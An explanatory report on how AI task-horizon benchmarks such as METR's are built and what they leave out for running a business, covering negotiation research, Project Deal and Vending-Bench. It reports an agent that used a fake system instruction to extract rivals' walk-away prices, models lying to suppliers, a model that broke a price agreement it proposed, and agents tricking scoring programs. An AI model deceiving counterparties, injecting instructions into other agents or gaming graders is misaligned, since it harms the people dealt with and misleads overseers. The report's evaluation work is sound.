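# What running a business demands that AI task-horizon tests leave out

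## What a task-horizon suite measures

An AI agent is an AI model that has tools, such as email, a web browser or a bank card, and takes many steps towards a goal on its own. Researchers and companies have put agents in charge of simulated businesses and some real shops, but the best-known measure of what agents can do comes from software work. A task-horizon suite is a set of tasks for which the testers know, or have estimated, how long a human expert needs. Testers use an agent's results on the suite to calculate its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent should succeed half the time. The main suite belongs to METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. By November 2026 the best agents had a time horizon of about a working week.

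Shopkeepers and managers also think in working weeks, so readers may compare a one-week horizon with a week of running a business. That work involves bargaining, spotting attempts to cheat, managing staff and suppliers, handling goods, and keeping up with a changing market. How relevant a one-week horizon is to such work depends on how METR measures it.

### From timed experts to a curve

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR times hired professionals as they do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools that the agents get. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. For example, if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For the first version of the suite, METR gathered more than 800 attempts,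 totaling 2,529 hours. Only about half the attempts on the longer tasks succeeded (286 of 558). METR had no human times for 21 tasks and used researchers' estimates instead.

Agents then try the same tasks. A program called a scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or text output. METR currently uses six independent runs per task, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and counts each run as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level. For a group of eight-hour machine-learning problems, that is the average score people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent got its score by tricking the scoring program, and correct them.

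The last step turns these successes and failures into one number. Agents do worse on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the decline:

$$p(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The difference between the two logarithms is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and the predicted chance of success is one half. A fitting program finds the values of $h$ and $b$ that best match the agent's record.

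Suppose an agent has a horizon of 40 hours and $b$ is 0.6. Take a task of 8 hours. The base-2 logarithm of 40 is 5.32 and that of 8 is 3, so the task lies 2.32 doublings below the horizon. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 1.39, $e^{-1.39}$ is about 0.25, and 1/1.25 is 0.80. The same sum for other lengths gives:

| Time the task takes a human expert | Predicted chance that the agent succeeds |
| --- | --- |
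| 1 hour | 96% |
| 8 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 35% |
| 200 hours | 20% |

The value of $b$ is made up but realistic. It puts the agent's 80% horizon at a fifth of its 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues found a four- to sixfold difference between the two in the models they tested.

A 50% chance of success on this curve can average together tasks an agent always completes and tasks it always fails. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time at roughly a third, failed every time at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The time a task takes a human is therefore only a partial guide to how hard it is for an agent, and a better guide in some ranges than in others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026)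 refitted the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, extra human time added almost no difficulty for the AI. Growth in an agent's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is thus a much smaller advance than growth from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### The tasks and the people who set the times

Nearly all the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks in the original suite, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An expert can write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples, in just under an hour. One eight-hour task is to make a program for testing share-trading strategies run thirty times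 faster without breaking anything. Each task is self-contained and comes with clear instructions on what to produce, and a program scores the result.

In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The change of tasks also moved the trend. For models since 2023, the doubling time, which is how long the horizon of the best models takes to double, was 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Changing only the choice of software tasks was therefore enough to shorten the estimated doubling time by about a fifth.

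The people who set the times average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they start each task without context, like a freelancer or someone in the first week of a job, and this makes them much slower. Kwa and colleagues compared outside contractors with METR staff on real repairs to code the staff maintained, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

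That comparison covers only a small set of repairs. Taken at face value, though, it means that a task that takes a newcomer two hours may take someone who knows the system between 7 and 24 minutes. A business owner is about as far from a newcomer as anyone can be. Much of what she does in five minutes is quick because of her years of experience, and METR's method of timing tasks isn't designed to measure that sort of work.

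### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. The strongest model in the paper, OpenAI's o3 from early 2025, reached 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the models' horizons, plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months, with hints of a faster pace since 2024.

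The faster pace turned out to be real, and agents soon became too capable for the suite to measure precisely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, recounts predicting in January 2026 that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 40 hours as the 80th percentile. Within weeks, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. An agent that passes nearly every task leaves few failures from which to estimate where its success rate falls to 50%, and the human times for many of the longest tasks were themselves guesses.

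METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers that winter, calls even the expanded suite nearly saturated. Small decisions in the analysis had also begun to matter. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of older models by less. In May METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

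METR published results from TH2, its suite of longer tasks, on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on the capabilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The choice of tasks largely reflects METR's interest in how soon AI could accelerate its own development, and METR did not set out to test running a business. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. A few of the added tasks call for judgement and have human graders, and the models did worse on these.

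The main measure, the task horizon, has kept rising. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year. A rough check supports this rate. METR estimated a horizon of five hours for the best model in December 2025, and an increase to forty hours by November 2026 is three doublings in eleven months, or about one every 3.7 months, though the two measurements come from different suites.

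The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their length. Human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, as Faisal notes, so "a working week" rests largely on somebody's opinion of how long a task would take. On 29 November a pseudonymous analyst, ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how uncertainty about human times affects METR's results in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one expert and another would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 40 hours into anything from about 17 to 92. The analysis did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger experts, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

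### What a horizon does not mean

The hours in a 40-hour horizon measure how long tasks take a human. The most common misreading is that an agent with that horizon can work unattended for 40 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a week-long task in a day or less. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share them out. A task is long in METR's sense when it is hard to split up this way, as in debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

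Running a shop combines short tasks with long ones. Serving 300 customers is 300 short tasks. But a discount on Monday can leave too little in the bank for wages on Friday, and a manager who is rude to a supplier in March may be refused a favour in June. Because earlier decisions affect later ones in this way, running a business is something like one very long task, with no obvious end point for measuring its length.

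METR says that even a horizon of a full working day does not show what share of jobs AI could take over, though people also read it that way. Its human times come from people without context, its tasks come from a few technical fields, and most jobs involve dealing with other people and produce work that a program can't score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

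A 50% success rate is also too low for a business that has to get many small tasks, such as payroll, right nearly every time. In the worked example above, the agent reaches 80% on tasks of about a day, and the formula gives 99% only for tasks of around 12 minutes. That last figure deserves little trust because it lies far out on the tail of the curve. Such a business would need something like a 99% horizon, but METR does not report one, because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a handful of faulty tasks could spoil the result.

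For the owner of a hypothetical small kitchenware shop with two part-time assistants, bookkeeping is one of the few jobs in an ordinary week that are close to a METR task. She can do it alone, and the totals either agree or they don't.

- She rings a supplier whose delivery is four days late and argues for money off the invoice.
- When the boxes come she unpacks them, counts the contents and sends back the cracked dishes.
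- A customer without a receipt wants a refund on a pan that may have come from another shop, and she has to decide whether to believe him.
- One assistant calls in sick on Friday night, and she talks the other into working Saturday.
- She matches the till against the bank account and files the sales tax return.
- She orders stock for December on a guess about what people will want.
- A rival down the road has cut the price of knives, and she chooses between matching it and dropping the line.
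- The lease is up in spring, so she sounds out the landlord about the rent.
- The lock on the back door sticks, and she waits in for the locksmith.

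## What the suites leave out and why

Kwa and colleagues list five ways their tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, and no task involves another autonomous agent. Few tasks require the agent to ration a scarce resource, few carry a penalty for a single mistake, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. Most of the kitchenware shop owner's weekly work differs from the tests in at least one of these ways. METR had practical reasons for designing its tests this way, and anyone who tried to build a similar test of shopkeeping would face the same problems.

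### Why test designers leave these things out

Automatic scoring saves labour, because testing one model takes about 1,000 runs, according to METR. Kwa and colleagues tried human grading on a small scale, using agents' repairs to METR's own code. The staff who maintained the code took 3.5 minutes per attempt on average. Outside contractors took eight, and their marks were much less consistent (correlations of 50 to 60%, against 88 to 91% for the maintainers). At the maintainers' pace, marking 1,000 runs would take 58 hours of expert time. These were small repairs, and a week's worth of work would take far longer to mark.

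Automatic scoring requires every task to end in something a program can check, which leaves little room for value judgements. METR found in follow-up work that agents do substantially worse when their work is scored holistically. Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's two lead authors, pointed out in a January 2026 note for METR that AI companies can train their models on any automatically gradable task, and that they train heavily on such tasks. A gradable test will therefore tend to overstate how well models do elsewhere, unless it is more realistic than the companies' own training tasks.

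A business does have one result that a program can read, its bank balance. But the balance reflects many decisions at once, and only after a delay, so the owner can't tell from it whether she was right to give a particular customer a refund.

The absence of other agents matters more for business. Kwa and colleagues expect that cooperating or competing with others would make tasks harder, because the agent would have to predict what they will do and sometimes respond in real time. In the January note, Kwa adds that METR has no tasks that involve back-and-forth with a human. A three-year time horizon might mean that an AI could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or someone who does the whole job alone. Kwa says there is no right answer, because no task tests the difference.

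METR wants its tasks to be self-contained so that they are fair to both people and agents, and a conversation partner would make that difficult. It would also be expensive. Witkin reports in *Against the METR graph*, a critique of the method, that METR paid the people it timed on its tasks $50 to $100 an hour before bonuses. At those rates, if testing a model took a thousand runs and each included half an hour with a person playing a supplier, the role-players would cost $25,000 to $50,000 per model. METR researcher David Rein guesses in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that the one-time cost of timing people on the main set of tasks was somewhere between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

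Role-players are also inconsistent. One who is tired on Friday may concede more than on Monday, which would make a model tested on Friday look like a better negotiator. An AI model could play the supplier more cheaply and consistently, but the results would then depend on how that model haggles.

Forgiving tasks are cheaper too. Failed human attempts don't count towards a task's length, so when a single mistake ruins an attempt, METR has paid for hours of work without getting a usable time. Kwa and colleagues cite this cost as one reason so few of their tasks punish single mistakes. It probably also discourages tasks in which people can run out of something they need, although the paper doesn't say so. Agents work under limits on time and text output, but METR sets these high enough that raising them would rarely help. Agents seem to find real scarcity hard. In two of the suite's tasks, the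 agent has to guess a hidden function and each probe for information is penalized, and these were among the hardest for models relative to their length.

Cash is scarce in a shop, suppliers have limited patience, and many mistakes can't be undone. A programmer who breaks something can usually restore yesterday's version, but an owner who pays a forged invoice may never recover the money.

A static environment makes results repeatable. METR compares models released months or years apart, and the comparison works only if they all face the same task. A changing environment would also affect people and agents differently. If prices changed every hour, a fast agent might finish before the first change, while the person whose working time is used to measure the task's length had to deal with five. But in a real market, a rival can cut the price of knives while the owner is still deciding what to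 charge for hers.

The suites also leave out physical work, which isn't among the five differences. None of the tasks needs a mouse, and an agent can solve all those in the main set by typing commands and editing text. Kwa and colleagues say this is because current models are relatively better at text. Testing an agent on unpacking dishes would require a robot or a hired assistant, as well as replacements for any broken dishes.

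### Sixteen kinds of mess

METR tried to measure how much such differences matter. Kwa and colleagues drew up 16 "messiness factors", features that they expected to be common in real work and to make tasks harder for agents. Two contractors and a researcher then marked which of them were present in each task, leaving out the very short tasks that take people only seconds. Slightly simplified, a task gets one point for each of these that is true:

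- It comes from a real problem or represents a whole real job, and nobody has cut it down to something easier.
- Success depends on careful use of a limited resource that the agent can't easily replenish.
- The agent can't easily return to the starting point.
- A fairly weak worker in the field would have more than a 20% chance of making an irreversible mistake in the first half of the work.
- The environment changes in important ways even if the agent does nothing.
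- It is hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect.
- The scoring is not entirely automatic.
- The result has to meet unstated requirements to be useful, and the scoring covers them.
- The agent doesn't know exactly what counts towards the score, and this makes the best course of action uncertain.
- Other agents or programs exploit the agent's weaknesses.
- The agent has no ready-made way to check its answer along the way.
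- The work needs real-time coordination with others, or between several processes at once.
- The agent has to modify itself or make itself a new tool.
- The agent has to make itself better at a wide range of tasks.
- The agent has to find out things it could not have known beforehand.
- An unusual constraint or property makes the task much harder.

The average task scored 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8. To separate messiness from length, Kwa and colleagues compared the actual success rate on each task with the rate predicted from its length. Each extra point of messiness was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points relative to the prediction. A task that scored 6 would therefore be expected to have a success rate about 32 points lower than a task of the same length that scored 2. The effect is large, but messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation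 that length left unexplained.

The result people cite most is that agents improved about as fast on messier tasks as on cleaner ones. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half. On tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. Agents did worse on the messier half throughout, but their progress on it showed no sign of a plateau.

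Witkin draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same experiment. No model scored above 30% on the messier half of the tasks, and he thinks this should have been the headline result because METR itself describes messier tasks as closer to real work. He has a point about the emphasis, but the messier tasks also tend to be longer, which explains some of the low scores, and the models he refers to date from early 2025 or before. The two readings are compatible, because agents can score lower on messier tasks and still improve at the same rate.

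The messiness scores are rough because people disagree about what counts as messy. Rein told AXRP that one colleague would call hardly any of the tasks messy, partly because a program scores them and partly because they come with instructions on what to do. In real work, Rein added, much of the challenge is figuring out what to do. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose factors they thought would trouble the models of the time. This probably exaggerates the penalty for mess, and it makes the 8-point figure a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026.

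Making a task messier for people can even make it easier for an agent. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a collection of documents, gave the files and folders meaningless names, and removed the name of the report that held the answer from the instructions. People's average time rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, rose from 34% to 50%. The original instructions had called the document the "AR report", but its name was "ARA report". The model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely. This is only one task, but it is a reason to be careful about judging what will be hard for an agent by what is hard for people.

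The most serious limit for business is the range of the scores. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, which is above everything in the suite. Arguing with a supplier about a late delivery scores about 12 on the same list, because it is a real problem with real money at stake, the supplier may exploit a weak position, nobody can take back a threat, and the owner may never know whether her arguments made any difference. A score of 12 is 8.8 points above the average task. At 8.1 percentage points of success rate per point, that lowers the predicted success rate by 71 percentage points. If the task's length alone predicted a success rate of 50%, the adjusted prediction would be minus 21%. The straight-line relationship can't hold that far out, and the suite has no tasks in that range to show what happens instead.

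A task can also be in the messier half without any of the features that matter most in a shop. It might be novel, hard to check and hard to reset, and still involve nobody but the agent. The closest the original suite came to a hostile counterparty was five tasks in which the agent wrote code that had to withstand an adversary. Kwa and colleagues noticed that newer models were much better at tasks that required defeating an opposing strategy, which is mildly encouraging, but opponents of that kind don't try to win the agent's sympathy. The similar trends are good evidence about moderately messy software work, but much weaker evidence about dealing with people.

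### Five demands of running a business

Five demands cover most of the business work that the suites exclude.

Bargaining means agreeing on terms with a counterparty, someone on the other side of a deal who has their own interests. Each side wants better terms than the other would like to give, and neither knows for certain how much the other would concede.

Resisting manipulation means recognising and withstanding deliberate attempts to deceive or pressure the agent into acting against its owner's interest. The agent also has to keep serving honest people, since refusing everyone would prevent fraud but drive away customers.

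Managing workers and suppliers means deciding who does what, checking that they have done it, and keeping them willing to carry on.

Handling physical goods, premises and equipment means knowing what condition they are in and changing it, either directly or by sending somebody. Examples include counting boxes, spotting a cracked dish and getting a lock repaired.

Adapting to a market means choosing what to sell, to whom and at what price, and revising these choices as customers, rivals and costs change.

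Bargaining and manipulation overlap because people bluff when they bargain. A supplier may say "I can't go any lower" when he could, and people who haggle expect that. It makes sense to count bluffs about one's own limits as bargaining, and lies about other facts, such as what was in the box or what the owner agreed to last week, as manipulation.

Business work is also hard for agents because jobs can be long, the agent may lack context that the owner has, and some results are a matter of judgement that is hard to score. These difficulties affect software work too. A job also involves one of the five demands if it would still be hard when it took ten minutes, the agent had all the shop's records, and a perfect judge scored the result. Haggling over an invoice would still be hard, because the supplier knows things that aren't in the records and reacts to what the agent says. Reconciling a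 year of accounts becomes easy once the job is short. Knowing why Mrs Patel always gets 10% off takes only context, which a line in the customer file can supply. Choosing a name for the shop is mainly a matter of judgement.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A longer time horizon should help an agent with long jobs, and better records should help when context is missing. Neither would necessarily help it deal with someone who is trying to gain an advantage over it.

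When the supplier's delivery is four days late, getting money off the invoice is bargaining. Making sure the next delivery comes on time and deciding whether to look for another supplier are management. If the supplier blames a breakdown when he had served a bigger customer first, and the owner drops her claim as a result, he has manipulated her. When the boxes arrive, somebody has to count what is in them. If the stock was meant for a holiday weekend, the owner may also have to cut prices to sell it, which is adapting to a market. Handling the whole problem might take her less than an hour. Two other parts, finding the late-delivery clause in the contract and working out the lost sales, are close to what task-horizon suites already test.

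A shop owner can't tell from what customers say whether they are lying to get a refund or are honestly mistaken. One customer says he bought a pan at her shop and lost the receipt, when he knows he bought it elsewhere. Another says the same thing and believes it, because he has mixed up two shops. She loses the same amount by refunding either of them, but only the first refund is a failure to resist manipulation. She therefore needs a refund policy that works tolerably well across liars, muddled people and customers who really did buy the pan from her. A test of this demand has to include honest customers, or an agent could get full marks by refusing every refund.

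The same case shows why resisting manipulation differs from hard-to-score judgement. The owner may never find out whether the man was lying, but someone who designs a test with an invented customer knows the answer from the start and can score the test automatically. The owner may also be able to tell from the pan, if it has a maker's mark or a brand that the shop has never stocked. Checking that is part of handling goods, and an agent with only a text chat would have to ask for a photograph or send an assistant to look.

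### Whether newer tasks fill the gaps

METR has changed its tasks twice since the original paper. The long tasks it added in January came from the same collection as most of the original ones and had since passed its quality checks (METR, 2026). METR mostly altered or removed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors, or agents could easily cheat. These repairs are sensible, but they make the suite cleaner than a shopkeeper's work, which includes dealing with confusing emails from suppliers.

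TH2, the longer suite from November 2026, goes further by including judgement tasks. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks partly fill the gap left by automatic scoring, but they don't involve a counterparty. In the table, "no reported change" means the published descriptions of the new tasks give no reason to alter the entry.

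| What the original suite leaves out | What this excludes from a business | Change with TH2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Results that only a person can judge | Judgements of quality and taste, which affect all five demands | Partly filled by the judgement tasks |
| Other agents with interests of their own | Bargaining; resisting manipulation | No reported change |
| Multi-turn interaction with a human | Managing workers and suppliers; most bargaining | No reported change |
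| Scarce resources, in nearly all tasks | Adapting to a market on limited cash and stock | No reported change |
| Mistakes that the agent can't undo, in nearly all tasks | Resisting manipulation when a payment is final; keeping the goodwill of staff and suppliers | No reported change |
| An environment that changes by itself | Adapting to a market | No reported change |
| Physical objects and places | Handling goods, premises and equipment | No reported change |

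## Bargaining with suppliers and buyers

Bargaining depends on each side's reservation price, the worst price at which it would still make a deal. For a buyer this is the highest price she would pay, and for a seller the lowest he would accept. If the buyer's reservation price is above the seller's, any price in between leaves both better off. The gap between the two is the surplus, and the agreed price determines how much of it each side gets. Each side has reason to hide its reservation price from the other.

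### How a few cents decide a shop's profit

A hypothetical kiosk sells only canned drinks, 40,000 cans a year at $1.50 each. Its costs apart from the cans, such as rent and wages, come to $23,000 a year, so it breaks even if it pays 92.5 cents per can.

The owner's reservation price is lower than that, because another wholesaler will sell her the same cans for 91 cents. Reservation prices depend on the best alternative in this way, as Zhu, Cui and colleagues explain in *PieArena* (2026), a study of how language models handle cases from a business-school negotiation course. Suppose her usual supplier would rather lose her custom than sell below 84 cents. The surplus is then 7 cents per can, or $2,800 a year. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) gives the usual formulas for dividing it, where $b$ is the buyer's reservation price, $s$ the seller's and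 $p$ the agreed price:

$$\text{buyer's share} = \frac{b-p}{b-s} \qquad\qquad \text{seller's share} = \frac{p-s}{b-s}$$

At 88 cents, the owner gets 3 of the 7 cents, or 43%.

| Price per can | Owner's share of the surplus | Kiosk's yearly profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 84 cents | 100% | $3,400 |
| 86 cents | 71% | $2,600 |
| 88 cents | 43% | $1,800 |
| 90 cents | 14% | $1,000 |
| 91 cents | 0% | $600 |
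| 93 cents | Worse than walking away | –$200 |

Paying 93 cents a can instead of 90 turns a $1,000 profit into a $200 loss. The owner has no reason to pay 93 cents when another wholesaler sells the cans for 91, but an agent that never looked for a second wholesaler might pay it. Some of the most valuable work in bargaining, such as finding other suppliers, therefore happens before anyone makes an offer.

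Suppliers and buyers usually bargain over more than price. Suppose the supplier's van already passes the kiosk every Tuesday, and delivering on that day would save him 2 cents per can and cost the owner nothing. The surplus would grow from 7 cents per can to 9, and both could gain. An agent can be good at finding such trades but bad at holding out for a lower price, or the other way round.

### Why there is no answer key

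A program can't mark an opening offer of 85 cents right or wrong, because one supplier will reply with 88 and another will stop answering emails. Whether 43% of the surplus is an excellent result or a poor one may depend on how hard the other side bargains.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, measured how much an agent's result depends on its opponent. They ran 9,840 negotiations in which agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained over a wholesale contract. The agents had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the goods was high or low. When both sides used the same model, the buyer's average share of the surplus was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. The strongest Alibaba model was capable, but it kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to the other companies'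 best models, so testing a buying agent against it alone would have overrated the buyer.

Progress in bargaining is hard to measure. If every shop and supplier switched to a better agent on the same day, the average split of the gains between them might not change.

Some parts of bargaining have right answers. The two sides should reach a deal when there is a surplus, and neither should accept a deal that loses it money. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, although they took about three rounds where ideally rational bargainers would have averaged 1.25. The weakest model from each company accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2% of cases, despite instructions to refuse them. The middle-tier models did so in 0.6% of cases, and the strongest never did. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5.2, date from around the end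 of 2025, so good models had largely stopped making this basic mistake by then.

The split also depended on the instructions, in which Liang and Xu told both agents how quickly the deal would lose value to each side with every extra round. These rates accounted for 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's design could explain. A business can choose what to tell its agent about the cost of delay, so a poor result may reflect the owner's instructions more than the model's ability.

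Having models negotiate with people is one way to get a steadier benchmark. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 negotiate with students at the end of an MBA negotiation course at an elite American business school. In a case about the price of a property, GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus across 68 negotiations. The students always played the seller, so some of that lead may come from the role. In a hiring case with seven terms, the students had just been coached on this type of negotiation and took 53.8%, but the difference could have been due to chance. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was thus at least roughly a match for trained beginners. *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found that people and language models achieved comparable total gains in the same bargaining games.

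Each agent in these experiments is told what the terms are worth to its side, but a shop owner may never have worked out what a Tuesday delivery is worth to her. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people often struggle to put such preferences into numbers, and an agent can't bargain well for an owner whose preferences it doesn't know.

### What the MIT competition found

In the largest study of negotiation between agents, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues invited people to write instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on the same model, so only their instructions differed. They negotiated with one another in a round-robin tournament, with cases ranging from a simple sale to contracts with many terms. According to Liang and Xu, the final dataset covers 182,812 negotiations and 286 prompt writers.

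Agents with warm instructions, which stressed friendliness and empathy, reached more deals and did better on the other main measures. Agents with dominant instructions got more for themselves when they made a deal, but created less value for the two sides combined. One entrant told its agent to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (MIT Sloan, 2026) reports that other agents often walked away from it and that it claimed little value. Nobody assigned warmth at random, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects.

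The overall winner's instructions had it analyse its role, rank the terms by importance and set a walk-away point before each negotiation. It reached agreement 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed. The agent that claimed the most value used a message disguised as a system instruction to ask the other agent for its opening, middle and final offers, promising that the reply would stay private. Agents that complied revealed their walk-away points. The overall ranking also counted the other side's satisfaction, and the deceptive agent did not win because its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4% of the field.

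### Project Deal

Most of these studies use imaginary goods, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a marketplace for real ones. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco each had $100 to spend on one another's belongings. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what prices. AI agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting the employees they represented.

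Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller, weaker model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning that people brought in the goods and exchanged them. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The stronger model, Opus, got better prices than Haiku as both a seller and a buyer. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap was 12 or 13% of the average price, which was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic warns that these estimates may overstate the price advantage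 if Opus agents were also better at picking promising deals.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), an earlier simulation of consumer sales, also found that larger models got better deals. In that simulation, the choice of seller model mattered much more than the choice of buyer model, whereas the two mattered about equally in Project Deal.

The people with the weaker agent don't appear to have noticed their disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for a standard test to rule out chance, so some people may have noticed a difference that the survey was too small to detect. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence, and they make sense because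 a seller who gets $38 for a broken bike can't know that another agent would have got $65.

In Anthropic's Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices set by sellers with aggressive agents. This seems to conflict with the MIT results, but Project Deal's instructions came from interviews of under ten minutes, while many entrants in the MIT competition designed their instructions carefully. Preparing for a negotiation probably helps an agent more than being told to be tough.

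Project Deal was also a friendly market. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and were spending their employer's money, and nobody's livelihood depended on the prices. Second-hand goods have no standard price, which leaves far more room for haggling than the 7 cents on a can of drink.

### Vending-Bench

The main test of bargaining with suppliers who may be dishonest is *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco. It has one simulated year to make as much money as it can, and its score is its bank balance at the end. It finds wholesalers through web search, orders from them by email, moves the stock into the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and the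 run ends early if the agent fails to pay for more than ten days in a row.

Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices, and some offer one thing and then try to substitute another. Even the honest ones try to get as much as they can. Deliveries arrive late, and a reliable supplier can go out of business, so the agent needs an alternative ready. Andon Labs reports that the best models all work at a steady rate throughout the year and buy at good prices, either by haggling persistently or by finding better suppliers.

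Vending-Bench Arena adds competition by having several agents run machines at the same location. The agents can undercut, trade with or email one another, but each is scored separately. In one contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

In September 2026 Andon Labs ran three new models six times each and published the results in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The table also includes two earlier models for comparison. Its last column draws on the same post and, for Claude Opus 5, on TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

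| Model | Average balance after a year | Did it lie to suppliers? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | No |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Yes |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Yes |

GPT-6 Sol also won three of the four Arena games among the new models, averaging $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. The $1,300 gap between Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 in the solo runs means little because most of the top models on the leaderboard have margins of error above $1,000.

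The score depends on pricing, stocking and refunds as well as bargaining, as a real shop's bank balance does. An agent can also buy badly and still finish with many times its starting money, because the machine's fee is $730 a year and there are no wages to pay.

### Whether profit from lies counts as skill

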